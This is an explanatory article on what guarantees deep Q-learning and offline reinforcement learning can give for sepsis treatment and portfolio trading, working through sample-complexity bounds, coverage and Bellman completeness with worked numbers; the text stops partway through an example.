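# What evidence and guarantees deep reinforcement learning needs before use in medicine and finance

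## How deep Q-learning makes decisions, and what its users need to know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a series of decisions, where each choice changes the situation for the next. A computer program learns a rule for choosing from data about past decisions and what followed them. In deep Q-learning, one of the most common versions, a neural network estimates how well each available action will turn out in the long run, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers have tried it on video games, supply chains, drug doses and share portfolios.

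In *Lifting the Veil* (2023), Lin, Li and colleagues wrote that theory has not kept up with the success of deep Q-learning. They argued that the method lacks the foundations to give many applications the guarantees they require, so users hesitate to adopt it "in safety-critical learning tasks, such as clinical diagnosis and financial investment". They asked three questions whose answers should raise users' confidence: why deep Q-learning performs so well; when it does better than traditional Q-learning, which fits simpler functions instead of a deep network; and how many samples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

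They cite no survey of users, but figures from hospitals are consistent with users being hesitant. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) covered 1,263 studies of all kinds of AI, not only reinforcement learning, and found that 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration. It is less clear whether theorems would overcome the hesitation. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the main gap is between a learned rule scoring well on a historical dataset and it actually improving care. A better theorem about learning would not close that gap.

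### The decision problem

Sepsis is an infection severe enough to make organs fail. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree on the doses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 17,898 sepsis patients, 2,315 of whom died, from a public database of intensive-care stays. It divided each stay into four-hour windows and treated each window as one decision.

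The state is what is known when a decision is made, here 48 numbers that include age, temperature, blood pH and whether a machine is helping the patient breathe. The action is what the doctor or program chooses, here one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward is a number that scores what follows. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 if the patient survived the stay and −15 if not, with smaller rewards along the way for changes in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure, and in lactate, which rises when tissue runs short of oxygen. The horizon is the number of decisions in one course of treatment. Their data ran from at most 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, which gives at most 18 decisions.

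A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A clinical protocol is a policy, and the habits of the doctors on a ward are a less explicit one. The return is the total reward collected over a course of decisions. It varies from patient to patient under the same policy, and its average is the policy's value.

An investor who adjusts a portfolio every day faces a problem of the same form. In *An intelligent financial portfolio trading strategy using deep Q-learning* (2019), Park, Sim and Choi described the state by the portfolio's current shares of cash and of each asset, plus five indicators of recent prices and trading volume. The horizon is one year of trading days. For each asset, the action is to sell a fixed amount, hold, or buy a fixed amount, so three assets give 27 possible actions and ten give 59,049. The amounts are fixed because deep Q-learning compares a finite list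 of actions and, as *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes, struggles when the action is a continuous set of portfolio weights.

Park and colleagues calculate the reward by comparing the portfolio's value on the next day with the value it would have had if the program had done nothing. Suppose the market falls and the portfolio ends the day at $98,500, but would have ended at $98,000 if the program had done nothing. The reward is 500/98,000, about +0.005, even though the investor has lost money. These rewards can therefore add up to a high total in a year when the investor loses money.

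Somebody chooses the reward, so the "best policy" is only the best by that measure. In Zhao's medical example, a policy rewarded for reducing length of stay, which seems a sensible goal, can do so by sending patients home too early.

### The Bellman equation and one update

The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting by a stated policy afterwards. When the stated policy is the best one, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

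Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E means the average over everything that might happen next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. So the worth of a dose now is the reward over the next four hours plus the worth of the best dose after that. Lin and colleagues use a version for a fixed number of stages, with no discounting and with the patient's or customer's whole history in place of the current state. Nothing follows the last decision, so the last Q-function is the expected final reward. The batch Q-learning they analyse starts there and works back to the first decision, using one regression per stage to estimate each Q-function from the one after it.

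Ordinary Q-learning gets there by small corrections. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write the rule as follows, where α is the learning rate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′)) − old Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a patient gets a little fluid and no vasopressor, and four hours later the SOFA score has fallen from 9 to 7 and lactate from 3.0 to 2.5. Raghu and colleagues' reward formula multiplies the change in SOFA by −0.125, which gives +0.25. It then takes the hyperbolic tangent of the lactate change, which limits the effect of large swings, and multiplies it by −2, which gives about +0.92. The reward is the sum of the two, about 1.17.

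The remaining numbers are invented. The old estimate for this state and dose is 6.00, the highest of the 25 estimates in the new state is 8.00, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The target is 1.17 + 0.99 × 8.00 = 9.09, which is 3.09 above the old estimate. Adding a tenth of that difference, 0.31, to the old estimate gives a new estimate of 6.31.

The 8.00 in this sum is itself an estimate, and the sum does not include whether the patient survived. The reward of +15 or −15 at the end of the stay affects the estimates for early decisions only through a chain of such updates. This makes good use of data, but it also lets an error in one state's estimated value spread to all the states that lead to it.

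In the simplest case, Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table with one cell for each pair of state and action. Yu and colleagues report that this version converges to the correct values with probability 1 if it visits every pair infinitely often and the learning rate and exploration method are suitable. But a table cannot have a cell for every combination of 48 continuous measurements, and a hospital's finite number of patients cannot provide infinitely many visits to each pair.

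### The network, the replay memory and the target network

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. In the sepsis study, the network takes 48 numbers as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 128 units, and outputs 25 estimates, one per dose combination. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. Because similar states share the same weights, the network can produce estimates for patients unlike any in the records. For the same reason, a correction for one patient shifts the estimates for others, and the convergence result for tables no longer applies.

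Early attempts to combine Q-learning with deep neural networks were unstable. Two techniques helped, one of which is a replay memory that stores transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a typical size of one million transitions. Successive transitions resemble one another because they come from the same patient or the same week of trading, so the program trains on small random batches from the memory. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced deep Q-learning with a replay memory and reported better results than any earlier method on six of seven video games.

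The target network addresses a different problem. The training targets depend on the network's own estimates, so every weight update also changes the targets. To limit this, a second copy of the network computes the targets, and its weights stay fixed for a set number of steps before being refreshed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a single design using both techniques exceeded human level on 29 of 49 Atari games in 2015.

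Taking the highest estimate also tends to make the targets too high. If two doses are both truly worth 8 and the network estimates them at 7 and 9, the target uses the 9. These errors accumulate over many updates, and Raghu and colleagues found that Q-values were often too high and led to poor policies. To correct this, they used a double deep Q-network, in which the main network picks the dose and the target network scores it. They also clipped the target network's outputs at ±20. Variants of this design are still in use, for instance in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026). All of these repairs improve training, but none measures how good the finished policy is.

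### Learning by trial and learning from records

A program that plays Atari learns by trial and error. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so that it also learns what happens when it takes other actions. If ε were 5%, a program at the bedside would choose one dose in twenty at random. Zhao explains that such unsafe exploration is unacceptable in healthcare, so work there is usually offline, meaning that the program learns from a fixed set of past records without trying anything out. In finance, poor decisions during exploration lose real money, as Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles.

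Q-learning can work offline because its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the doctor did next. The doctors' way of choosing actions is called the behaviour policy. If the network overestimates the value of a dose that doctors rarely gave, a program learning by trial would give the dose, see the poor result and lower the estimate. An offline program can't test the dose, so the estimate stays too high and the policy recommends the dose. The policy's reliability therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the records contain the states and actions that a new policy would lead to. Raghu and colleagues had few records of their sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15. The learned doses for these patients differed from the doctors', and the researchers advised that relying on the policy for them might be unwise.

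A patient's record shows what happened after one dose, but not what would have happened after the other 24. In finance, Park and colleagues could calculate the result of every feasible trade on every past day, because they assumed that their trades were too small to move prices and went through immediately at the closing price. Where these assumptions hold, past prices show what a different trade would have earned. But those prices cover only one history, and next year's market may not resemble it.

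Most clinical work concerns treatment rather than diagnosis, the medical example Lin and colleagues give. Of 21 intensive-care papers that Liu, See and colleagues reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), 16 dealt with drug doses, three with the timing of an intervention, one with the choice of drugs and one with target laboratory values. In diagnosis, the program repeatedly decides which question or test comes next. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) models a consultation with a limited number of turns, penalizing every question but sometimes rewarding one that uncovers a symptom the patient has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (2023) describes a program that chooses the next panel of tests, but it does not use deep Q-learning. A bad action in these settings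 wastes a test or misses a clue, and the serious harm comes later, through a wrong diagnosis.

### Five things that "guarantee" can mean

A hospital can check a prediction of death against who died, but a policy is harder to check. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe the step from prediction to reinforcement learning as a move from asking what will happen to asking what should be done, and past records don't contain the correct answer to the second question. Lin and colleagues' three questions are about a learning method, but a hospital or a fund has to judge one particular policy. Someone who offers it a "guarantee" may be making any of five claims.

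1. The learning method finds a near-best policy. This claim limits the gap between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy that the method produces from a given number of records. Lin and colleagues' theorems are of this kind, and they limit the gap on average over the datasets one might have drawn. A small gap need not impress a doctor. If the method comes within 2 points of the best value and current practice is already within 1, the new policy may be the worse of the two.

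2. This policy has a stated value, for example an average return between 8 and 10 with 95% confidence. Raghu and colleagues made a first estimate, which came out higher for their policy than for the clinicians, and added that they could not easily give statistical guarantees. Their policy names exactly one dose for each state. Wherever the doctor had given a different one, the estimate had to lean on a fitted model instead of on what happened to the patient.

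3. The policy beats current practice. This takes a comparison, with the uncertainty on both sides included. In trading, the other side might be the fund's present strategy, after costs. Published claims of this sort are plentiful and weak: *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024) found that every intensive-care article it reviewed reported an algorithm outperforming the clinicians, always in retrospective data, and it rated the risk of bias as high in all of them.

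4. A rare harm stays below a stated rate. An average can improve while this gets worse. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 patients die under current practice, and that a new policy saves 20 of them but kills 10 others with too much fluid. Deaths fall to 120, and ten people are dead who would have lived. Low rates also take many cases to establish. If a harm has not occurred in 300 independent courses of treatment, its true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. Zhao adds that a limit on the expected amount of harm may not be enough when a single violation is severe, and that fixed limits on individual actions may be necessary.

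5. The result still holds after launch. Any figure for the other four comes from a particular period, and from hospitals or markets as they then were. Zhao lists what shifts in a hospital: the patients, the workflow, the capacity, the standard of care, and the staff themselves, who may learn to anticipate the system. Markets change with regulation, technology and the behaviour of other traders, and Hoque and colleagues warn that the usual convergence guarantees may fail when they do. Some of the change can come from the policy itself, since a new way of dosing brings patients into states that the old records seldom contain.

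## How much data the theorems ask for

A learning method that trains on a finite set of records usually ends up with something worse than the best possible policy. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the shortfall. Murphy (2005), in *A Generalization Error for Q-Learning*, defined the shortfall as the average difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the learned one on a new set of cases, such as the next patients to arrive. A simple bound looks like this:

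best value − value of the learned policy ≤ c / √m

Here m is the number of records and c stands for all the other factors. If c is 10, coming within 1 point of the best value takes 100 records, and coming within half a point takes 400. If c is 1,000, coming within 1 point takes a million. The theorems below differ in what c includes and in whether the right-hand side falls as fast as 1/√m.

### Batch Q-learning in small trials

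Murphy had in mind clinical trials for chronic disorders in which researchers randomize a patient again to one of several further treatments at each relapse. Each patient supplies one sequence of three to five decisions, and the researchers know the probability of every treatment because they set it. The method is the batch Q-learning described earlier, with one regression per decision.

The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training data. If the method chooses among finitely many functions, and the correct Q-functions are among them, a sufficient number of courses is

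n = (3M′)² × (16L)^(2(T+2)) / (2ε⁴) × ln( 2(T+1)|F| / δ )

There are T+1 decisions, and 1/L is the smallest probability of any action. M′ limits the size of the functions, |F| measures how many there are, and the permitted shortfall is a fixed multiple of ε. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 3.9 to the logarithm, but halving ε to get more accuracy multiplies n by 16. The middle factor increases n even more, since with two equally likely actions and five decisions it is 32^12, or about 1.15 × 10^18. Murphy remarked of a version for linear functions that the number "will be large for any reasonable accuracy".

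Part of this growth arises because few patients' records match a given policy at every decision. With two equally likely treatments, only one record in 32 matches at all five. The proof compensates by weighting records by one over the probability of each action, which contributes a factor of L per decision. The 16s come from inequalities for how an error at one decision spreads to earlier ones, and a tighter proof could shrink them. Murphy's second theorem, for Q-functions that are linear in p features, has no 16s and requires data in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. But it has a factor of p^(2T+1), which is a billion for ten features and five decisions.

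The bound may also be pessimistic because it depends on how accurate the Q-function is, while a policy depends only on how the Q-function ranks the actions. Adding 1,000 to every action's estimated value in a state makes the estimates badly wrong but doesn't change which action is chosen.

### A simplified deep Q-network

Murphy's first theorem already covers some neural networks, but an analysis of the deep Q-network came later. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, observed that while the target network stays fixed, training the main network is an ordinary regression. They replaced the replay memory with n fresh, independent transitions in each of K rounds, and assumed that training always finds the best-fitting network. In their setting, decisions continue forever, with a discount factor γ. Their bound on the shortfall is the sum of an algorithmic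 error, which shrinks with more rounds, and a statistical error, which shrinks with more data.

After K rounds, the algorithmic error is 4γ^(K+1)/(1−γ)² times the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99, the error starts near 40,000 times that reward and takes about 1,050 rounds to fall to the size of the reward itself, which is 1% of the largest possible return. Each round uses new data, although Fan and colleagues expect a similar analysis to cover a fixed dataset.

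The statistical error falls in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+r)), where n is the amount of data, r is the number of state variables and β measures how smooth the functions are. If β = 1, which roughly means that the functions' slopes have a limit, ten variables give an exponent of −1/12, so halving the error takes 2^12 = 4,096 times the data. With the 48 measurements of the sepsis study, it takes 2^50 times the data, or about 10^15. If each function is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, the exponent is −1/3 and halving the error takes only eight times the data. A hospital would need some reason to believe that its patients' outcomes can be split up this way.

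The horizon has a much smaller effect on this bound than on the one in Murphy's theorem. The bound depends on the horizon through 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. But it also contains a coverage coefficient, which can be very large, and it assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that the functions being fitted can represent the result of every update.

### The 2023 theorem, term by term

Lin and colleagues returned to a fixed number of decisions, T. In simplified form, their Theorem 1 limits the average shortfall by

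C × Σ (t = 1 to T) Σ (j = t to T) (3μ)^(j−t) × √( approximation error at stage j + sampling error at stage j )

The approximation error is the mean squared distance between the true Q-function and the closest function the network can represent. It would remain even with unlimited data, but a larger network reduces it.

The sampling error depends on the network's capacity, which Lin and colleagues measure with a covering number. This is the number of functions needed so that every function the network can represent is close to one of them. For linear models and simple networks with k adjustable parameters, the sampling error is roughly k × log(2m)/m. A larger network increases the sampling error, so choosing a network means compromising between the two errors.

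The sample size m counts whole courses of treatment, so a patient with 18 dosing decisions counts once. A plain network with 48 inputs, two layers of 128 units and 25 outputs has k = 26,009 parameters. For the 17,898 patients in the sepsis study, k × log(2m)/m is about 15. That is too large to be useful, even before including constants and the horizon.

An error at stage j affects the targets for all earlier stages. The bound multiplies the error by 3μ for each step back, which gives the factor (3μ)^(j−t) at stage t, where 1/μ is the smallest probability of any action in the data.

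Lin and colleagues compare their result with Murphy's first theorem. When the linear functions considered include the correct one, the error falls as m^(−1/2) in their result and as m^(−1/4) in Murphy's. But Murphy's second theorem had already reached roughly m^(−1/2) for linear functions, under further conditions. Lin and colleagues make a clearer advance by working out how small a deep network's approximation error can be for certain kinds of Q-function.

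### Why depth helps with some rewards

Deep networks have an advantage when the Q-function is flat except for jumps and is zero for most states and actions. Lin and colleagues divide the space of states and actions into N^d small cubes, where d is the number of variables. The function is piecewise constant if it has a single value on each cube, and spatially sparse if it is nonzero on only s of them. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward of 1 if it ends up holding an object above a certain height, and 0 otherwise.

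A linear model built from smooth functions overshoots on both sides of a jump. A network's units produce ramps, and the difference between two steep ramps is close to a step. One hidden layer can make such steps along each variable separately. A second layer can combine them so that the output is nonzero only inside one cube, where every variable is in the right range. A small error remains on the sloping edges, and steeper ramps shrink it. In one illustration with 36 squares, four of them nonzero, and ramps of width 0.01, the formula limits the error to about 0.027 for function values of at most 1.

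The second layer therefore reduces the approximation error, while the capacity stays about the same as that of a shallow network or linear model with the same number of parameters. The paper uses this to explain why deep Q-learning performs so well. Having many variables is still a problem, because the resulting bound requires data roughly in proportion to N^d. With 48 measurements and two drug doses, each divided into just two ranges, there are 2^50 cells, again about 10^15.

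Q-functions in medicine are also unlikely to look like this. Lin and colleagues argue that Q-functions are sparse and flat because the rewards are. That can hold when outcomes are predictable, but a Q-function averages over everything that might happen next. If a patient's only reward is 1 for surviving, the Q-function is the probability of survival, which is above zero in almost every state and can change gradually with blood pressure. Their second result, for functions that vary smoothly between jumps, fits medicine better, but its error falls more slowly as m grows. The daily trading reward described earlier is neither flat nor mostly zero, since it changes with prices.

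### What each further decision costs

The double sum shows how quickly the bound grows. With two equally likely actions μ is 2, so 3μ is 6. For five decisions, the factors add up as follows:

5 × 1 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 36 + 2 × 216 + 1 × 1,296 = 1,865

For a single decision the sum is 1. The largest factor is 1,296, which multiplies an error at the last decision when it is carried back to the first. Because the sampling error falls as 1/√m, offsetting that factor takes 1,296², or about 1.7 million, times as much data. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, always with equally likely actions, which is the most favourable assumption.

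| Actions | Decisions | Largest factor | Data needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 36 times |
| 2 | 5 | 1,296 | 1.7 million times |
| 2 | 10 | 10 million | 1.0 × 10^14 times |
| 25 | 5 | 32 million | 1.0 × 10^15 times |
| 25 | 18 | 7.5 × 10^31 | 5.7 × 10^63 times |

The last row uses the dimensions of the sepsis problem. With 17,898 patients and the network described above, the sampling error is about 15, and the bound, ignoring constants, allows a shortfall of about 3 × 10^32 points. The rewards for survival and death are only 30 points apart, so the bound, though correct, gives no information about the policy.

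Corollary 2 of the paper replaces the double sum with a closed formula that appears to be missing a square in one denominator. For two actions and five decisions, the printed formula gives −9,331, but a limit on a shortfall can't be negative. Adding the square gives 1,865.

### What a large bound does not prove

All these results are upper bounds, so they give an amount of data that is enough but don't show that a method would fail with less. Lin and colleagues say their bounds "behave exponentially badly in the time horizon", and they attribute this to how little they assume about the problem.

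Showing that the data is necessary requires a lower bound, a proof that no method can succeed on every problem of a given kind with fewer records. Some exponential growth in the data required is unavoidable if the reward may depend on the whole history. For example, a treatment might work only if five two-way choices all go the right way, with no sign of progress before the end. If past choices were random, one record in 32 contains the successful sequence, and it takes 95 records to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 25 options and 18 decisions, one record in about 10^25 would contain it. Medicine is seldom this extreme, because blood pressure and lactate show along the way whether a treatment is working. Even in the five-choice example, though, the 95 records needed are far short of a factor of 1.7 million.

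The need for more data when there are many variables is better established. Fan and colleagues point out that their rate matches a known lower bound for estimating functions of the same smoothness, so a better proof could not improve it without further structure in the problem.

The theory is most complete for tabular problems, but gaps remain even there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner with a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action on request. In this setting, the best bound on the data Q-learning needs is about 1/(1−γ) times the bound for methods that first estimate how states follow one another and then plan. For γ = 0.99, that factor is about 100. A hospital has no such simulator of its patients, so these results do not apply to it directly.

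### Assumptions that records may break

The theorem of Lin and colleagues requires every action to have a probability of at least 1/μ in every situation. A finite list of actions does not guarantee this, although they call the condition mild and write that it covers problems with such a list. If doctors never gave the highest vasopressor dose to patients with normal blood pressure, that action has probability zero there, no finite μ exists, and the theorem does not apply. If they gave it to one such patient in 1,000, 3μ is at least 3,000. A randomized trial can meet the condition by design. A trading program can also meet it by calculating the result of every possible trade, but the theorem also requires m independent courses of decisions, and a market has only one connected price history.

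The limit on the Q-function also contains an error. Lin and colleagues assume that each reward is at most U in size and conclude that no Q-value exceeds 2U, but five rewards of U add up to 5U. The conclusion holds for two decisions, or where large rewards are rare enough, but not in general. Using T × U instead would probably repair the proof, but the constant C depends on this limit, so it would then grow with the horizon too.

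The theorem also bounds only the average shortfall over possible training sets, and a hospital has just one. Because the shortfall is never negative, the bound does imply a weak confidence guarantee. If the average shortfall is at most 0.1, then at most one training set in ten gives a shortfall of 1 or more. The hospital cannot tell from the theorem whether its own training set is one of those. Murphy's version includes a confidence level, so it is closer to what a safety case needs, but it too applies to the training procedure rather than the finished policy.

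### The beer game

Lin and colleagues tested their ideas on the beer game, a standard exercise in supply-chain management. Four parties, from manufacturer to retailer, each see their own stock and decide how much to order, aiming to keep total costs low. A deep Q-network played one party. The other three followed a base-stock policy, ordering enough to bring their stock back to a set level.

To measure the effect of data, the researchers trained on each sample only once. A network with four hidden layers performed poorly with fewer than 1.5 million samples, but its costs then fell and came close to those of the base-stock policy at about 3.5 million. A network with one hidden layer was still unstable. On real demand records for three products, a three-layer network needed about 3 million samples to come close to the same benchmark.

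The sepsis study's 17,898 patients, with at most 18 decisions each, supply at most about 322,000 transitions. The sepsis and ordering problems are too different to compare directly, and the need for data varies widely between tasks. In the same paper, a simulated recommender system stabilized after about 3,000 samples. Training on the millions of samples produced a policy that only roughly matched a simple ordering rule managers already have.

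The experiment supports the claims about depth and rewards better than the claim about the horizon. More layers helped only up to a point. Five were slightly worse than four in the simulation, and five and seven were worse than three on the real demand data. When the researchers switched to the game's usual reward, which has many more separate pieces, the deep network lost much of its advantage, and on the real data it hardly converged. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results below 1.5 million samples to exponential growth with the horizon, but they did not vary the horizon, and a network that was slow to train would have produced the same curve.

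### Bounds since 2023

Later work has moved closer to the algorithm used in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, studied a network that collects its own data, taking a random action with a probability ε that falls over time. They proved that the error falls as 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay memory, so halving the error takes four times as much data, not 4,096 times. The data requirement grows only in proportion to the number of input features.

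They achieve this by assuming that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the best Q-function exactly and that training starts close to that setting. Both assumptions are strong. When a reviewer objected to the second, Zhang and colleagues replied that it concerns the optimization, not the quality of the first policy, and that no one can currently do better for functions with so many local minima. They also varied the replay memory from 400 to 2,500 samples in the Atari game Pong and found that the shortfall from a perfect score was almost proportional to 1/√N. This is encouraging for Pong, but a hospital can't use the result as it stands because the method learns by trying random actions.

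Their formula for the sample size also seems to contain a misprint. Solving their error bound for the number of samples puts (1−γ)⁴ in the denominator, but the printed formula has it in the numerator. For γ = 0.99, the two versions differ by a factor of 10^16. Anyone planning a study from one of these theorems should rederive the formula first.

Successive transitions resemble one another, but Fan and colleagues assumed they were independent. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) allows dependence that fades exponentially with time. The error then falls as n^(−s/(2s+2d)) instead of n^(−s/(2s+d)), where s is the smoothness and d the effective number of variables. For s = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 2^22, or about 4.2 million, times the data instead of 4,096 times.

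Halgryn and colleagues also measured the dependence in three standard test problems. Sampling from a replay memory reduced it but did not remove it, so the older assumption of independence was false in all three. It is less certain that dependence increases the data needed by as much as the new rate suggests. In their proof, dependence by itself reduces n samples to the equivalent of about n/log n, which is a small loss. Much of the slowdown comes from a term containing the square of the network's capacity, and they give no lower bound to show that this is unavoidable. When patients are treated separately, the dependence is mostly within each stay, but for a trading program it runs through the whole dataset, and the theorem still assumes that the process generating the data does not change over time.

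Guarantees without a discount factor also require a lot of data. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) covers decisions that continue indefinitely and count equally. The required sample size grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 256 times the data. It also grows as the fourth power of a coverage coefficient.

For medicine, some of the researchers behind the 2023 theorem, including Lin, chose a different method. In *Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote that deep Q-learning is unsuitable for planning treatment over several stages because treatment decisions require solid theoretical guarantees, which deep networks lack. They replaced the network with kernel regression, which estimates a new patient's result from a weighted combination of similar past cases. Their error bounds do not depend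 on the number of input variables, though they assume smooth rewards. In simulated cancer trials, the method did better than linear Q-learning and at least as well as deep Q-learning, with much less training time.

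## Conditions that more data cannot replace

Learning from past records depends on which functions a network can represent and which situations doctors and traders encountered. A larger dataset reduces random error but changes neither of these conditions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys what theorists can prove about them when a problem has too many states to list in a table.

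### Divergence with unlimited data

Much of this theory studies fitted Q-learning, which runs one regression per round, as does the simplified deep Q-network that Fan and colleagues analysed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996, in a result that Jiang and Xie restate, that the estimates can grow without limit even if the dataset is infinite, every regression finds the exact best fit, and the class of functions contains the correct Q-function. The last condition is called realizability.

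A simple version of the example has two states and one action. The next state is always the second one, and every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of 0. The fitted function has one weight, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. Half the records come from each state, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Suppose w starts at 1. The estimate for the second state is 2, so the target for both states is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The first state's records fit best with w = 1.98 and the second state's with w = 0.99. The least-squares fit to all the records is w = 1.188. Each further round multiplies w by 1.188, and after 50 rounds it is about 5,500. Adding records in the same proportions does not stop this growth, because each regression still gives the same answer.

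The proportion of records from each state does matter. If 99% came from the second state, where this system spends nearly all its time, each round would multiply w by about 0.992 and the estimates would shrink towards the correct value.

### Bellman completeness

Learning fails in the example because the targets for the two states are equal, but the function can give both states the same value only when w is 0. Bellman completeness rules out such cases because it requires the function class to contain the exact Bellman update of every function in it.

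A larger network can satisfy this condition less well than a smaller one. In the same example, take a class that contains only the function with value 0 everywhere. Updating it gives 0 everywhere again, so the class is complete. Now add the function with values 1 and 2. Its update has values 1.98 and 1.98, which match neither function, so the larger class is incomplete. Giving each state its own weight would restore completeness here. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states more generally that adding a single function can break completeness. In ordinary prediction, adding functions to a class never makes its best approximation worse, but a developer who enlarges a Q-network has no such assurance about completeness.

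The records also don't show whether a fitted function is consistent with its own update. Suppose that half the patients in state A move to state B, where the reward is 10, and half to state C, where it is 0. Without discounting, the correct values of A, B and C are 5, 10 and 0. Each patient's score is the sum of the squared differences between estimate and target at both steps. The correct values score 25, because A's value differs by 5 from the value of either next state. The wrong values 5, 7.5 and 2.5 score only 12.5. Choosing the function with the lowest score therefore gives a wrong answer, even with infinite data. Observing two independent next states for the same patient would solve the problem, but each patient goes through a given four-hour period only once. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative that estimates the random part with a second regression and subtracts it, but this works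 only if the second regression's functions can represent the updates.

### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the records match a new policy. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of a pair's share of the new policy's decisions to its share of the records. Both shares are discounted, so later decisions count for less. If 5% of a policy's decisions would be to give a high vasopressor dose to patients with a certain blood pressure, and such decisions make up 0.5% of the records, C is at least 10. If the policy would make a decision that the records don't contain, C is infinite.

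C compares individual decisions, so it can stay small even when the horizon is long. Importance sampling reweights whole courses of treatment, so it would need exponentially more data as the horizon grows.

Jiang and Xie bound the error in a policy's estimated value in terms of C, assuming Bellman completeness and n independent transitions.

1. The Bellman error is the difference between a function and the exact result of updating it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function's average squared Bellman error over the records is at most about V_max² × log(|F|/δ)/n. V_max is the largest possible return and |F| is the number of functions in the class.
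2. No decision is more than C times as common under the new policy as in the records. The average squared error under the new policy is therefore at most C times as large.
3. Errors add up over a course of decisions. An error of e at every decision contributes e + γe + γ²e and so on, which comes to e/(1−γ).

Taking the square root of the squared error and combining the steps gives

error in the estimated value ≤ V_max/(1−γ) × √( C × log(|F|/δ) / n )

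up to a constant factor. Suppose a patient's only reward is 1 for surviving, so V_max is 1. Let γ be 0.95, C be 10 and the log term be 20, and aim for an error of at most 0.05, or five percentage points of survival. Then n is 400 × 10 × 20 / 0.0025, or 32 million transitions, leaving out the constant. With the sepsis study's 322,000 transitions at most, the same formula allows an error of about 0.5.

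A log term of 20 is also optimistically low, since at 95% confidence it corresponds to only about 24 million functions. If each of the 26,009 weights in the sepsis-sized network described earlier could take only two values, the log term would be about 18,000, and the requirement would rise to about 29 billion transitions.

This calculation is for evaluating one policy. A method that searches for the best policy compares estimates for many policies, and a large error in any estimate can cause it to select the wrong one. The C in its bound is therefore the largest coefficient among all the policies it could select. If every sequence of treatments leads to a different state, C is at least the number of possible sequences, so no dataset can keep it small.

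### Sample sizes that cannot suffice

The 32 million is enough when both conditions hold. Two lower bounds cover cases in which one of them is weaker.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) replaces Bellman completeness with realizability, the assumption that every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of d known features. It also assumes that the records vary as evenly as possible across all the features. These assumptions make learning easy in ordinary regression, but the paper proves that for H decisions in a row, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

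The proof uses a problem in which small differences multiply. With eight features, each stage has four ordinary states and one special state, which has twice the value of an ordinary state at the same stage. The policy passes through the special states, but the records contain only ordinary ones. The only informative reward comes at the last stage and is +1 or −1, like a coin toss. After ten doublings, a bias of 1/1,024 in the coin changes the policy's value from 0 to 1. Detecting that bias takes about a million tosses. With 18 doublings, an even smaller bias has the same effect, and detecting it takes about 69 billion tosses.

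The special states are missing from the records, so C is infinite in this problem, and poor coverage could explain the difficulty. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learning can still be hard when coverage is good. In their problem, C is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner has only two candidate functions, one of which is exactly right. Any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as the cube root of the number of states.

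Their example has one real decision. The first action has a known value, equivalent to a 3/8 chance of success. The second leads to one of many intermediate states, from which the chance of success is either 1/4 or 1/2, and the learner has to find out which. But the records also include intermediate states that the second action never leads to. These end in failure or in a third outcome whose reward the records don't show. Foster and colleagues chose the numbers so that the overall frequencies are identical in both cases:

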